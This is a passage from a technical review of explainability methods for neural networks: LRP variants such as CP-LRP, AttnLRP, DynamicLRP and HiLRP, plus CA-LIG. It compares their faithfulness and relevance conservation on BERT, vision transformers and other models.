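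The same team then tested ordinary attention in BERT, an older language model. They masked one word at a time, recorded the change in the score, and compared these changes with the relevances. On short film-review excerpts, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. When they applied the CP-LRP rule in only some layers, it helped most in the middle and later ones. These results led You and colleagues to conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. But on longer reviews, the two methods' correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

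These results seem to contradict the 2024 tests, but the two studies measured different things, since removing many words cumulatively in order of relevance is a different test from removing each word alone. In the cumulative test, AttnLRP remained slightly better on the short excerpts, at 0.83 against 0.79, but CP-LRP did better on the longer reviews, at 6.75 against 6.36.

Ranking words by the measured effect of deleting each one alone did poorly in that cumulative test, scoring only 3.14 on the longer reviews. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so deleting one damning word may barely change the output even if the network uses all such words. Agreement with single-word deletions is therefore a useful check, but it does not define faithfulness for long texts.

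### Rules for every operation

Each new type of layer has usually required new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, tried to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of whole layers. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward.

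The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, and LRP sometimes needs others. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so the software keeps neither a nor b, but LRP needs both to split the relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate a and b. It then completes the postponed split and passes the relevance along the path it has already searched.

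DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for text, images and sound. One of the networks was Mamba, which doesn't use attention. In a perturbation test on ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient × input scored about zero. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, an existing LRP program 1.69, SmoothGrad 1.50 and gradient saliency 0.73. These results independently support the advantage of LRP over gradients in the 2024 tests.

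In question answering, the most relevant token fell within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. It fell within the official answer in 93.7% and 95.1% of cases, respectively. The model's own answer is the fairer comparison, because LRP should explain that answer even when it is wrong.

A rule that covers an operation may still be a poor one. For a sum, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues had rejected this division for linear classifiers in 2015 because it can make evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

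Users of the software still have to choose settings. For ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. The maps are also more exposed to the flaw that You and colleagues found, because the software works with single operations and two programmers can write the same formula as different sequences of operations.

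### Context between tokens and layers

In Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG), Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, use "context" to mean the way tokens influence one another and how that influence develops through the layers. Even two words at opposite ends of a document can be context for each other. The context-aware detector in SR maps uses the word differently, to mean the image area around a conspicuous spot.

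CA-LIG is not a form of LRP, although its last steps closely resemble the method of Chefer and colleagues:

1. In every block, apply integrated gradients to the tokens' lists instead of the input, with 50 steps from a neutral baseline to the actual lists.
2. Add up the results for each token to get its relevance R, and normalise these values.
3. Multiply them by the gradients ∇A of the class score with respect to the attention weights, average over the heads and add the identity matrix: Ā = average(∇A × R) + I.
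4. Normalise the rows of Ā and multiply the matrices of all the blocks.

The first step conserves relevance in a sense, because integrated gradients add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. Normalising the values, adding the identity matrix and multiplying the matrices each break this equality, so the final map does not conserve relevance, although Mersha and Kalita describe it as doing so. The map is better read as a measure of influence between tokens. Unlike the map of Chefer and colleagues, it keeps negative values.

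In their example from an internet discussion, CA-LIG highlighted "lack belief" and "gods" together as evidence for the topic of atheism. In a test of plausibility on film reviews, CA-LIG also matched the words that people had marked as reasons better than gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and two attention methods did. For photos of cats and dogs, Mersha and Kalita inserted and deleted patches in order of importance, a test more relevant to faithfulness, and report better results than the baselines. Their baselines do not include AttnLRP, so the experiments cannot show whether CA-LIG improves on the best version of LRP.

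### Vision transformers and language models in 2026

Many newer image transformers progressively merge neighbouring patches, or let each patch attend only to those nearby. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, applied AttnLRP to five such networks, using plain gradients for operations that AttnLRP had no rule for. They compared the results with those of their own method, HiLRP, which sorts all operations into four types with one rule each. The table shows the total relevance as a share of the class score, and how often the brightest pixel lay on the object.

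| Network | AttnLRP, share | AttnLRP, on object | HiLRP, share | HiLRP, on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

As in the RMSNorm example, the zeros arise from normalisation layers to which the software did not apply the special rule. The maps still look sensible because the brightest pixel can be in the right place even when the values cancel to zero. Anyone who judges LRP maps of transformers only by eye could miss such an error, but adding up the relevances is a quick way to catch it.

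HiLRP itself does not conserve relevance well down to the pixels. In one network, only 13% of the score reaches them. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to LRP-γ in the first layers and claim exact conservation only for tokens.

They also warn that the photos mostly show large objects in the middle. On two other measures of localisation, a fixed bright blob in the centre beat every real method. Agreement with estimated Shapley values of image regions is a stronger test. On Swin-T, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM, 0.31 for SmoothGrad and 0.21 for gradient saliency. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.08. This comparison did not include AttnLRP.

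HiLRP treats attention weights as constants, as Ali and colleagues did. In a direct comparison, this approach kept 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29%. AttnLRP nevertheless located objects better on ViT-B, a network without merging. *Playing the network backward* describes another method from 2026, DAVE, that also holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. AttnLRP's critics therefore have a stronger case in vision, though mainly about conservation, which AttnLRP deliberately gives up in the softmax.

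Language researchers increasingly use relevance for other tasks. *CRANE* (2026) adds up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text to find the neurons in multilingual models that serve a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model is running, to reduce false statements by models that handle both text and images.

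*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces language model failures by recording how relevance flows between token vectors in successive layers. This would normally take a separate backward pass for each vector, so the software processes many vectors together and drops weak connections.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to three transformer architectures for data from individual cells. The researchers measured the faithfulness of several combinations of rules and kept the best one for each architecture.
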